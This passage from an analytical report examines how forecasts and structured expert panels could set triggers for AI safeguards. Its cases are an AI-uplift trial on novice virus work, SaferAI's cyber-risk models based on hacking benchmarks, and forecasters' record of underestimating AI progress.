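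Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered a follow-up survey that gave the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately (ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists), it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

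These changes are small for a result that surprised most of the panel, but they are not unreasonable, because a trial with novices provides little evidence about skilled attackers or laboratory accidents. The forecasters' estimates also moved closer together in the follow-up. They had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so it is unclear how much of this agreement came from the new evidence and how much from a wish not to stand out.

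The researchers then described possible results of a repeat trial with newer models. If 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, the median forecast of outbreak risk was 0.3%. If 25% did so, while only 5% succeeded with the internet alone, it was 0.7%. If 50% did so, it was 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that the earlier panel gave for a world in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus.

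Forecasts of this kind are well suited to triggers because they connect the risk to a measurable result. If a regulator wants a safeguard in force once the annual risk of an outbreak reaches 1%, a straight line between the panel's answers for 25% and 50% puts that point at about 38% of novices with AI succeeding. The regulator could write that success rate into the rule instead of the risk of an outbreak. The panel did not expect such a result soon. After learning the 2025 results, the median forecaster predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

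### Two errors in opposite directions

The panels expected AI models' test scores to rise more slowly than they did, and overestimated how much the same generation of models would help people with practical work. The two errors reflect the difference between answering a question and getting work done. An expert who writes a test question has already noticed the problem and described it in the right terms. A novice has to notice and describe the problem, judge the model's answer, and then carry it out by hand. Hong and colleagues suggest that many novices could not judge the advice they received or think of the right follow-up question. Both groups in the study named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

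Forecasters may also have relied on the VCT result when they predicted the trial's outcome. According to a METR (2026) post by a researcher who helped run the trial, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Someone who knew this could reasonably expect o3 to be a good tutor. But part of the error was unrelated to AI, because the median forecaster also expected nearly twice as many novices to succeed with the internet alone as actually did.

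It would be a mistake to correct for these errors by assuming that AI will always help novices less than experts expect, because errors in the models' advice can disappear with the next release, while novices' lack of manual skill would be a lasting obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models to find out whether poor advice or lack of skill mattered more. It focuses on a planning step that requires only a computer, where AI should have been most useful.

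The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with getting the planning step right, but according to the notebooks, only 29 of them used a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 completed the task, so the success rate for the manual part could have been as high as 41% (12/29), compared with 21% (12/56) in the original analysis. The 41% is an upper limit because people who planned correctly may also have been better than average in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written questions better.

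A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger effect, and the panel's forecast of 7% for 2026 could be too low. Half of the forecasters gave answers between 6% and 7.5%. That range is very narrow, given that the technology's progress on the VCT had recently surprised a similar panel. The forecasters may have overcorrected by staying so close to the previous result.

### What a 1% trigger would have done

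The numbers from the first survey can show how a forecast trigger would have worked in practice. Suppose that in early 2025 a regulator had required a biological safeguard as soon as the forecast annual risk of a major epidemic reached 1%. The formula from the previous section was

R = p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀

Here p is the probability that AI matches the top team on the VCT by early 2026, r₁ is the risk if it does, and r₀ is the risk if it does not. The median expert's answers give r₁ = 1.5% and, as an approximation, r₀ = 0.3%. The trigger is met when

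p > (1 − 0.3) / (1.5 − 0.3) = 0.7 / 1.2 ≈ 58%

The panel would have had to think the result more likely than not. But most participants did not expect it until after 2030, so the median forecaster must have given it less than a 50% chance of arriving by then, let alone by early 2026. Even a 50% forecast would have produced an overall risk of only 0.9%, and a 10% forecast would have produced 0.42%.

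So when o3 reached the VCT result in April 2025, this rule would not have required the safeguard until somebody updated p. By the panel's own estimate, the risk had already risen to 1.5%, well above the trigger.

The 0.3% only approximates r₀ because participants gave it without assuming that AI would fail to match the virologists, so it already includes some chance that AI would match them. If a forecaster had put that chance at 10%, for example, an unconditional risk of 0.3% would imply that r₀ was about 0.17%, since 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% is about 0.3%. The probability needed to meet the trigger would then rise from 58% to about 62%, so the approximation makes the rule look slightly more sensitive than it was.

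The rule would have missed the crossing because p was too low. The regulator could improve it by treating an observed result as certain. As soon as researchers confirmed that a model had matched the virologists, p would become 1 and the forecast risk would rise to 1.5%, whatever the panel had expected. Someone would have to run the test on each new model, with the human comparison already in place. The trigger would also depend entirely on r₁, and later evidence suggests that 1.5% was too high for the models of 2025, so the corrected rule might have exaggerated the danger.

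A rule based on practical help could have failed in the opposite direction. In the earlier example, a developer had to start building filters once forecasters saw a 20% chance that a model would at least double novices' success rate in the laboratory. For the Active Site trial, the median forecasts were a 27% success rate with the model and 12% without it. Since that is more than double, most of the panel would probably have put the chance well above 20%. The developer would have started work, and the trial would then have found no significant effect. This false alarm would be tolerable if it only led the developer to build filters early, but more serious if the rule had blocked a release.

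Waiting for trials would avoid such false alarms but would be slow. According to METR's post, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Developers launched four new frontier models while it ran, and they usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The post proposes running trials about every six months to check the quicker tests, at least where a developer can tighten its safeguards after release. It also recommends that developers build safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed, because the filters for biological content probably took months of engineering.

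A developer could commit to start building a safeguard and pay for a trial once a model scored highly on a quick test such as the VCT. Until the trial finished, a panel's forecast of the result would determine how much of the safeguard to switch on. The actual result would then replace the forecast. Because the panel's question would resolve within months, the developer could drop forecasters who repeatedly did badly. Under this arrangement, work on the safeguard would have begun in April 2025, when o3 matched the virologists, even though most of the panel did not expect that result for another five years.

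## Structured expert elicitation on cyber risk

Criminals attack computer systems every day, so researchers have far more data on cyber risk than on man-made epidemics. But those data don't show how much more damage attackers would do with an AI model that scores 60% on a hacking test instead of 20%. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that develops risk management methods for AI, have asked cybersecurity experts to estimate this. The experts judge in advance how much a model with a given score would help attackers, not when a model will reach that score. A developer or regulator could then look up the expected harm as soon as a new model is tested.

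This approach avoids the error that made the hypothetical 1% trigger for biological risk fail, where the panel underestimated how soon AI would match expert virologists. Here the trigger depends on an observed score and on the experts' judgement of its consequences, and the judgement is much harder to check than the score.

### From a test score to an expected loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how to estimate the yearly loss from one type of attack. For cyber risk, the calculation multiplies four factors:

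L = N × A × P × D

N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from a success. The researchers first use past incidents and statistics to estimate these values for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. A specialist then reviews the estimates. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad estimates, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three.

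A panel then estimates how AI would change each factor. The organisers show the experts a task from a hacking test and ask them to suppose that it is the hardest one a model can solve more than nine times out of ten. The experts estimate what the factor would be if attackers had full access to that model. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a curve relating test performance to the factor's value.

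To use this as a trigger, a regulator could require stronger safeguards once a model's test score implies an expected loss of $250 million a year (an invented figure) from one type of attack.

| Invented figures | Without AI | With AI, first estimate | With AI, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker groups | 200 | 250 | 250 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate | 5% | 7% | 9% |
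| Loss per successful attack | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $100 million | $210 million | $270 million |

The panel raised the success rate by two percentage points and changed nothing else, which was enough to push the total past the trigger. At 3,000 attempts a year, any success rate above about 8.3% meets the trigger.

Other industries already set limits on risk itself. American aviation rules, for example, require that failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues want AI developers and regulators to be able to set comparable limits, such as 90% confidence that a model with a certain score would cause more than $1 billion in expected yearly damage.

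### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI's panels follow the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method. Each expert first studies the material alone and writes down an estimate with reasons. A facilitator then leads a discussion to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test people's reasoning, but the experts do not have to reach a consensus. Each expert then makes a second estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically.

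In the full protocol, experts give four numbers for each estimate: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. An expert might give a success rate of 8%, a range from 4% to 15%, and 80% confidence in the range. Experts tend to make their ranges too narrow when organisers ask for, say, a 90% range. Letting them choose a range first and then state their confidence in it reduces this overconfidence.

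The studies also borrow from superforecasting. Malcolm Murray, who leads research at SaferAI, qualified as a superforecaster about a decade ago. In Good Judgment's *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray*, he says that he based the studies' group discussions and written reasons partly on that experience, and that a superforecaster joined one session to challenge the thinking of experts on cyber and biological risk. This approach can combine specialists' knowledge with a generalist's habits of reasoning about probability.

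### A pilot on one step of an attack

SaferAI first tried the approach on a single probability, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). This was the probability that a criminal group attacking a large company would successfully develop and deploy malware if the earlier steps of the attack had worked. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated it at 25% for a group not using AI.

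The experts based their estimates on Cybench, a test of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each task, which is a rough measure of difficulty. The pilot used five tasks, with solve times from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours.

The researchers invited 20 experts to a two-hour online workshop, and 11 accepted. Two of them could not attend, two left after the first hour, and the researchers excluded two more who had misunderstood the question, which left only five people's answers for the harder tasks. The experts had 15 minutes per task, including five for discussion and two and a half to revise their estimates.

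The experts thought the AI models of the time would raise the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a model that could solve even the hardest tasks, they estimated 40% to 65%. This range is wide mainly because the experts worked in two separate groups that reached different conclusions. Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solved hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that few criminals would know how to use a model well, and that competition tasks are tidy and isolated, whereas a real operation involves many connected problems.

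For the hardest task, the three remaining members of group A gave final estimates of 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in group B both gave 38%. The average is about 58%, far from every individual estimate. The median is 70%, but replacing one member of group A with someone who agreed with group B would have lowered it to 38%, enough to change whether the median crossed a 50% trigger.

The discussions probably made each group more uniform. On the easiest task, one expert started at 75% and moved to 30% after hearing from colleagues. By the last task, the groups were far apart even before discussion, with first estimates of 65% to 75% in group A and 37% to 38% in group B. Splitting the panel was fortunate, because a single group might have settled on one view and hidden the disagreement.

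Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimates from one task to the next because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Others asked what defences the company had and how long the criminals had to succeed. Participants needed a more detailed scenario and more time, and SaferAI provided both in its next study.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues extended the method to nine types of attack, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. To choose the nine, they combined lists of attackers, targets and methods, then removed combinations that were unrealistic or repetitive, or in which they expected AI to make little difference.

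They divided each attack into steps with the help of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 categories. A model includes a step only if failure there would stop the attack. The overall chance of success is then the product of the chances for each step, given that the one before it succeeded:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Small improvements at each step therefore compound quickly. An attack with five steps that each succeed 80% of the time succeeds about 33% of the time. If AI raises each step's success rate to 90%, the attack succeeds about 59% of the time.

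The researchers linked each factor to one of two tests. They generally used Cybench for factors that depend on cryptography or the creative use of tools. For factors that depend on weaknesses in everyday software, they used BountyBench, which contains 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. In October 2025, the best models solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench.

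Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. (Ransomware attackers lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment.) This model has ten factors, and each expert had to make estimates for five tasks per factor, or 50 in total. Each estimate consisted of four numbers and a written reason, so each expert had to produce 200 numbers and then revise them in a second round. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part.

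A computer simulation then combined the experts' answers. It picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values to get a yearly loss. It repeated this many times to estimate how likely different losses were.

The simulation also takes account of lopsided ranges. For quantities such as the damage per attack, it calculates the average as

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

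where m is the best guess and a and b are the lowest and highest possible values. If an expert's best guess is $1 million and the limits are $0.5 million and $6 million, the average is $1.75 million. A regulator who simply multiplied the best guesses would underestimate the expected loss.

The nine experts differed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers, and their disagreement grew as the tasks became harder. They differed less about probabilities, perhaps only because a probability cannot exceed 100%. A few very high estimates strongly affected the results. The simulation's average loss was higher than at least three-quarters of the individual results, so a trigger based on the average could be met when one based on the median was not.

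The experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert who disagrees with most colleagues has a reason to give a wider range. Murray and colleagues scored how consistently each expert did this, from 0 (no relationship between the width of the range and distance from the group) to 1 (ranges always widened with distance). The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. One expert, who had apparently overlooked the baseline, gave a figure for attacks with AI that was only a third of the figure without it.

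The AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine models, most of all for email fraud by amateurs. A system able to solve every task in both tests would raise it further. No single factor explained most of the increase. The researchers call these results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, partly because the estimates of AI's effect in eight of the nine models came from a simulated panel.

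### Simulated panels

In the simulated panel, one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. The researchers told the model to work out what each test task required, propose a range, check whether it was overconfident, and then give a final estimate. They used only one round because a second did not noticeably improve the answers.

On the ransomware model, where this panel could be compared with the human one, the simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. Such differences multiply in the total, which would be one-eighth as large if the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each 50% lower, and about one-thirty-seventh as large if each were 70% lower. The human experts did expect a much greater increase in total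 risk than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as great.

Nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth, but if the human experts were right, a trigger based on the simulated panel would take effect too late. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps only because they were five versions of the same model. They sometimes made logical errors, predicting less help from a model that could solve a harder task than from one that could solve only an easier task, even though the instructions said that the more capable model could solve both.

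In two of the nine models, expected loss was lower with late-2025 AI than without it. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI tools could hinder skilled attackers, which is plausible. But they also gave narrower and more even ranges than the baseline. This removed some of the rare, very large losses from the calculation and lowered the average, so part of the apparent decline may be unrelated to AI's effect on attackers.

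The argument for simulated panels is mostly practical. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which also examines language models as panellists, notes that a three-round study with people typically takes three to four months and that some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. A regulator could rerun a simulated panel whenever a new model came out, and an auditor could repeat it with the same instructions. The ransomware comparison suggests that language models could estimate the many probabilities while human experts concentrate on the few quantities, where the two panels disagreed most.

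### Panel size, shared opinions and ageing tests

Few people know both AI and cybersecurity well, and fewer have the time for such a study. Murray and colleagues write that a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work. To reduce fatigue, they let people answer in their own time and skip any step that would succeed at least 85% of the time without AI, since AI could add little there. These measures help, but nine of the 43 people approached volunteered, so the panel may still differ from the wider field in ways nobody can measure.

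Larger panels are possible when the questions are less demanding. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts. But size helps only if people's errors are at least partly independent. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, a panel of n experts is worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, nine experts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and 272 are worth just under 2. The organisers would gain more by recruiting people who rely on different evidence, such as police investigators, insurers and company security staff, than by adding more people who have read the same reports.

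The factors can also be correlated. If AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, more criminals may attempt them. Doubling the success rate doubles the expected loss if the number of attackers stays the same, but triples it if there are also 50% more attackers. The nine models do not directly represent this connection. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that most current models treat their factors as independent and that this is rarely justified. They explain that this is hard to fix because somebody would have to estimate the correlation for each pair of factors. Five factors form 10 pairs, and ten factors form 45. SaferAI's method captures some of the connection indirectly, because every factor depends on the AI's test performance and each simulated result uses a single expert's answers.

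The tests become outdated quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 55% in 2025. Once a model can solve every task, all later models receive the same risk estimate, even if they are more capable. A regulator could switch to a harder test, but the experts would then have to produce new estimates. Jackson and colleagues see promise in more open-ended tests, such as the simulated computer networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to evaluate AI models.

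The pilot's two groups disagreed about whether competition-style tasks reveal anything about real attacks, so harder tasks would not settle the disagreement. Murray and colleagues concluded from the pilot that more of these tasks would not help, and recommended controlled trials that compare people's success with and without AI. However, trials can cover only existing models and some kinds of attacker; nobody can run a realistic trial of espionage by a major state, for example.

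The two tests also leave out some important abilities, including deception. Yet in the models, late-2025 AI had its largest effect on email fraud, which depends on deception. That estimate rests on the assumption that an AI system that is good at technical tasks is also good at writing convincing messages.

The risk models also leave out safeguards. They count everything the AI can do as available to attackers, because people were still finding ways around the protections on leading AI models. This makes sense for measuring the danger, but a developer also needs to know how much its safeguards would help. In the invented example, AI adds $170 million to the expected yearly loss. If a safeguard denied attackers 80% of that help, the addition would fall to $34 million and the total to $134 million, well below the $250 million trigger. Without a factor for access, the rule would treat the AI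 as equally dangerous with or without the safeguard.

Jackson and colleagues describe an alternative method that does include defences. It represents attackers, defenders and AI capabilities in a single network of probabilities and calculates the chance that the risk exceeds a limit. A high enough chance could trigger a pause in deployment or a mandatory audit. This method is closer to a forecast trigger than SaferAI's estimates of yearly loss are, but it also needs many expert judgements, and there is little historical data to check them against.

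### Cybercrime losses as a yearly check

One way to test such judgements is to ask experts to forecast a figure that is published annually. In the mid-2026 round of LEAP, its recurring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert's forecasts depended on how fast AI would progress up to 2030.

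| Year of losses | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The experts saw a one-in-four chance that losses in 2031 would be $93 billion or more if progress is rapid. Many respondents expected AI-assisted deception, such as faked video and personalised messages, to be a main cause of future losses. Cybench and BountyBench do not measure the ability to deceive people.

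Most of the experts appear to have expected cybercrime losses to grow more slowly than in recent years, even if AI advances quickly. Reported losses roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, growing about 27% a year, and at that rate they would reach about $86 billion in 2031. The median forecasts imply growth of about 22% a year if AI progress is rapid and about 14% if it is slow. The experts may have good reasons to expect slower growth, such as better defences, but the next few annual reports will show whether they were too optimistic.

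The FBI published its 2025 figures in April 2026, so the 2026 figures should arrive in the spring of 2027. An organiser could then give more weight to the forecasters who came closest and ask everyone to revise their estimates for 2028 and 2031. A yearly figure can also expose a bad risk model. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage when the published losses show no such effect, in which case its makers would know to look for the error.

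The FBI's total is less suitable as a trigger. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), an article on the bureau's annual report, gives the 2025 total as $20.877 billion from more than a million complaints. Of these, 22,364 were related to AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because victims often cannot tell whether a criminal used AI. Total losses could therefore rise or fall by billions for reasons unrelated to AI, and the AI-related count could grow only because victims became better at recognising AI. The FBI also publishes the figure months after the year ends, too late for a safeguard to prevent those losses.

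LEAP's forecasts do not cover how much a particular safeguard would reduce these losses. The institute has completed private research on AI and cyber risk and has said it will publish some of it, but it does not appear to have done so as of early December 2026. The published evidence from structured panels on AI and cyberattacks therefore still comes mainly from SaferAI's small studies.

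## How accurate outside forecasters have been on AI

The track record of forecasts about AI's abilities comes mainly from a tournament in 2022 and a panel that began in 2025. Superforecasters and experts both tended to expect slower progress than AI developers achieved, so a safeguard trigger that relied on their forecasts would often have taken effect too late.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups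 of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

On AI, both groups were too low. The table shows the probability that each gave to results that AI went on to achieve.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
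| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and a forecast of 8.6% has 0.84, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

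A single wrong belief about the pace of AI progress could explain all four mistakes, because each result depended on AI models improving quickly. If the results had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen.

The experts gave the AI results about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, yet the two groups tied in overall accuracy. This may be partly because the superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology, though both groups expected it to advance faster than it did. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50, and the experts' was $3.50. A general caution about new technology would have made the superforecasters more accurate on hydrogen and less accurate on AI.

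The institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. On average, individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Their median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Even so, a developer that pays for a panel should at least check its forecasts against a trend line, which takes almost no effort.

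### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, began in the summer of 2025 and will run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its founding paper, describes monthly surveys of a panel that includes experts such as computer scientists and economists, 60 superforecasters with good results in geopolitical tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. The tenth survey, in June and July 2026, covered possible benefits of AI such as longer lives and faster economic growth, according to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

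Some questions can be resolved within months, but others may never have a clear answer outside the panel. For example, panelists forecast artificial general intelligence by estimating whether and when more than half of the panel will agree that it exists. The median expert put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80% and expected it in 2050 if it does happen.

These are some of the forecasts that can already be compared with events. Several come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a review by a panel member who also scored his own predictions.

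| Measure | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% by about the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert), 3.5 hours (median superforecaster) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
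| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The questions about the end of 2026 close in a few weeks. Some of them are decided by the highest score AI has reached by then, so if AI has already passed a forecast, that forecast's error cannot shrink.

The programming result came especially fast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected a score of 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score around the time the survey closed in December 2025, and Todd gives the best score at the end of that year as 53%. These percentages are rough because, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them.

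Forecasters also underestimated AI's progress in mathematical research. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous math problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that even in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. AI appears to have solved one in September, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

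Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. His review concentrates on questions he had answered himself, so it is not a systematic sample. It also shows that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now. Alexander notes that some experts doubt there is a systematic problem. But forecasters underestimated AI's abilities from the 2022 tournament to the surveys of 2026, so bad luck is a weak explanation.

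Superforecasters may no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the same people's answers from mid-2025 and nine months later. On a ten-level scale of how important AI will be by 2040, superforecasters raised their average by 0.39 and experts by 0.20. The median superforecaster also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert expected.

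### A survey of people who follow AI

People who follow AI closely were more accurate about 2025. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, analyses AI Digest's survey of 421 people. Most had heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Half of the 421 expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

The forecasters' median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also nearly right about a test of machine learning research, and slightly overestimated the score on a software engineering test. They forecast 62% on Cybench, the hacking test, but the result was 82%. Their worst miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion against a forecast of $16 billion.

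The survey also included a capability threshold from OpenAI's safety framework at the time. Under that framework, OpenAI rated the risk that its models would help people create biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threats. A "high" rating meant, for example, that a model could give meaningful help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field. The median respondent saw a 30% chance that the rating would rise from medium to high in 2025, and it did. That forecast would have required OpenAI to act if it had agreed to start preparing safeguards at 20%, but not if it had set the trigger at 50%.

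### How underestimates delay a trigger

If a panel consistently underestimates AI progress, a trigger based on its forecasts will go off late, even if those forecasts rise at the right time. Suppose the true chance that a capability arrives within a year is 5% in January and doubles every four months, to 10% in May and 20% in September. A well-calibrated panel would reach a 20% trigger in September, but a panel that always gives half the true figure would not reach it until the following January, when the true chance is 40%.

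More generally, if the true probability doubles every d months and the panel reports a fraction k of it, then

delay = d × log₂(1/k)

A panel that reports a quarter of the true probability is two doublings late, or eight months in this example. If the safeguard takes nine months to build, the delay uses up most of the preparation time.

This calculation assumes that the panel keeps revising its forecasts as the capability approaches. The tournament's participants answered in 2022 and could not revise their forecasts when later models came out, so their 2.3% forecast for the olympiad probably exaggerates how badly a standing panel would have done by early 2025. LEAP's regular surveys reduce this problem. But if panelists think a capability is five years away when it is one year away, their forecast for the next twelve months may not reach the trigger before the capability arrives.

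### Correcting for a panel's bias

The simplest way to correct for forecasts that are too low is to lower the trigger. If a panel reliably reports half the true probability, a 10% trigger takes effect when the true probability reaches 20%. But nobody knows the fraction in advance, and it differs between questions. A trigger based on superforecasters' estimates would have had to be below 2.3% to catch the olympiad result, while 20% was low enough for OpenAI's biological threshold. Very low triggers also produce many false alarms. If a panel correctly gives each of 50 capabilities a 2% chance, a 2% trigger will require preparations for all 50, and on average only one will arrive.

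Lowering the trigger also mixes up how cautious the regulator wants to be with how wrong it thinks the panel is. If the panelists learn from their mistakes, as LEAP's superforecasters seem to be doing, the rule will become stricter without anyone deciding that it should. It would be clearer for the regulator to keep the trigger at 20%, publish a correction to the forecasts, and update that correction as results come in.

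Another option is to give more weight to forecasters with better past scores. This requires enough questions to distinguish skill from luck, and AI questions provide fewer independent tests than there are questions, because many depend on the same pace of progress. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will score well on all of them in a year of rapid progress, but may do badly when progress slows. Heavy weighting would also lose some of the benefit of combining many opinions, which was large in the 2022 tournament.

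A good record on other subjects is not enough to decide which forecasters to trust on AI. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) points out that his own group of successful forecasters, Samotsvety, was relatively confident that AI would be transformative, while the forecasters in the institute's tournament were more doubtful. A developer could choose either group for its record, and the answer would be very different depending on the choice.

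Selecting forecasters only for their accuracy on AI questions is more promising. The institute's chief executive has written that it is using LEAP to identify the top AI forecasters. The AI Digest survey gives some reason for optimism, since its median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, whereas most LEAP panelists, answering later, expected less than 32% even by the end of 2026. But one year of results from the survey was not enough to show which view of AI's future was better. On the benchmark questions, people who expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030 did only slightly worse than people who expected it later, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

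A regulator could also use the upper part of the panel's range instead of the median. This requires no track record, and it prevents a complacent majority from outvoting a worried minority. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the highest quarter of superforecasters' predictions put the score at 60% or more by 2030, while the median expert predicted 33%. The best score had reached 53% by the end of 2025, so the higher predictions were much closer to the pace of progress, though even some of them may have been years too slow.

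Individuals' ranges have a similar weakness. Respondents to the AI Digest survey could give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the machine learning test, where the median was accurate, 87% of the ranges contained the result. That share fell to 70% on Cybench and 58% on revenue. The ranges were least reliable on the questions where the median was furthest off, which is where a regulator would most need them.

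Each of these corrections would have made the panel's forecasts for the laboratory trial with novices less accurate, because the forecasters had expected too much from AI in that trial. A correction based on test scores should therefore apply only to forecasts of test scores. The upper part of the range is a reasonable basis for small steps, such as commissioning a trial, but a poor one for stopping a release, since a quarter of the panel could then impose a large burden on everyone else.

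### Why short questions cannot validate forecasts of catastrophe

Even a panel with excellent scores on AI benchmarks could be badly wrong about catastrophes. In the surveys on biological risk, experts put the yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI matched top virologists. Ten years of experience would barely help to choose between the two figures. The chances of ten years without an epidemic are

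(1 − 0.003)¹⁰ ≈ 97% and (1 − 0.015)¹⁰ ≈ 86%

A decade without an epidemic is likely under either figure, so someone who began by thinking the two equally plausible would end that decade giving the lower one a probability of only 53%. It would take about 250 years without an epidemic to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1, but a single epidemic in a given year would favour the higher figure by 5 to 1.

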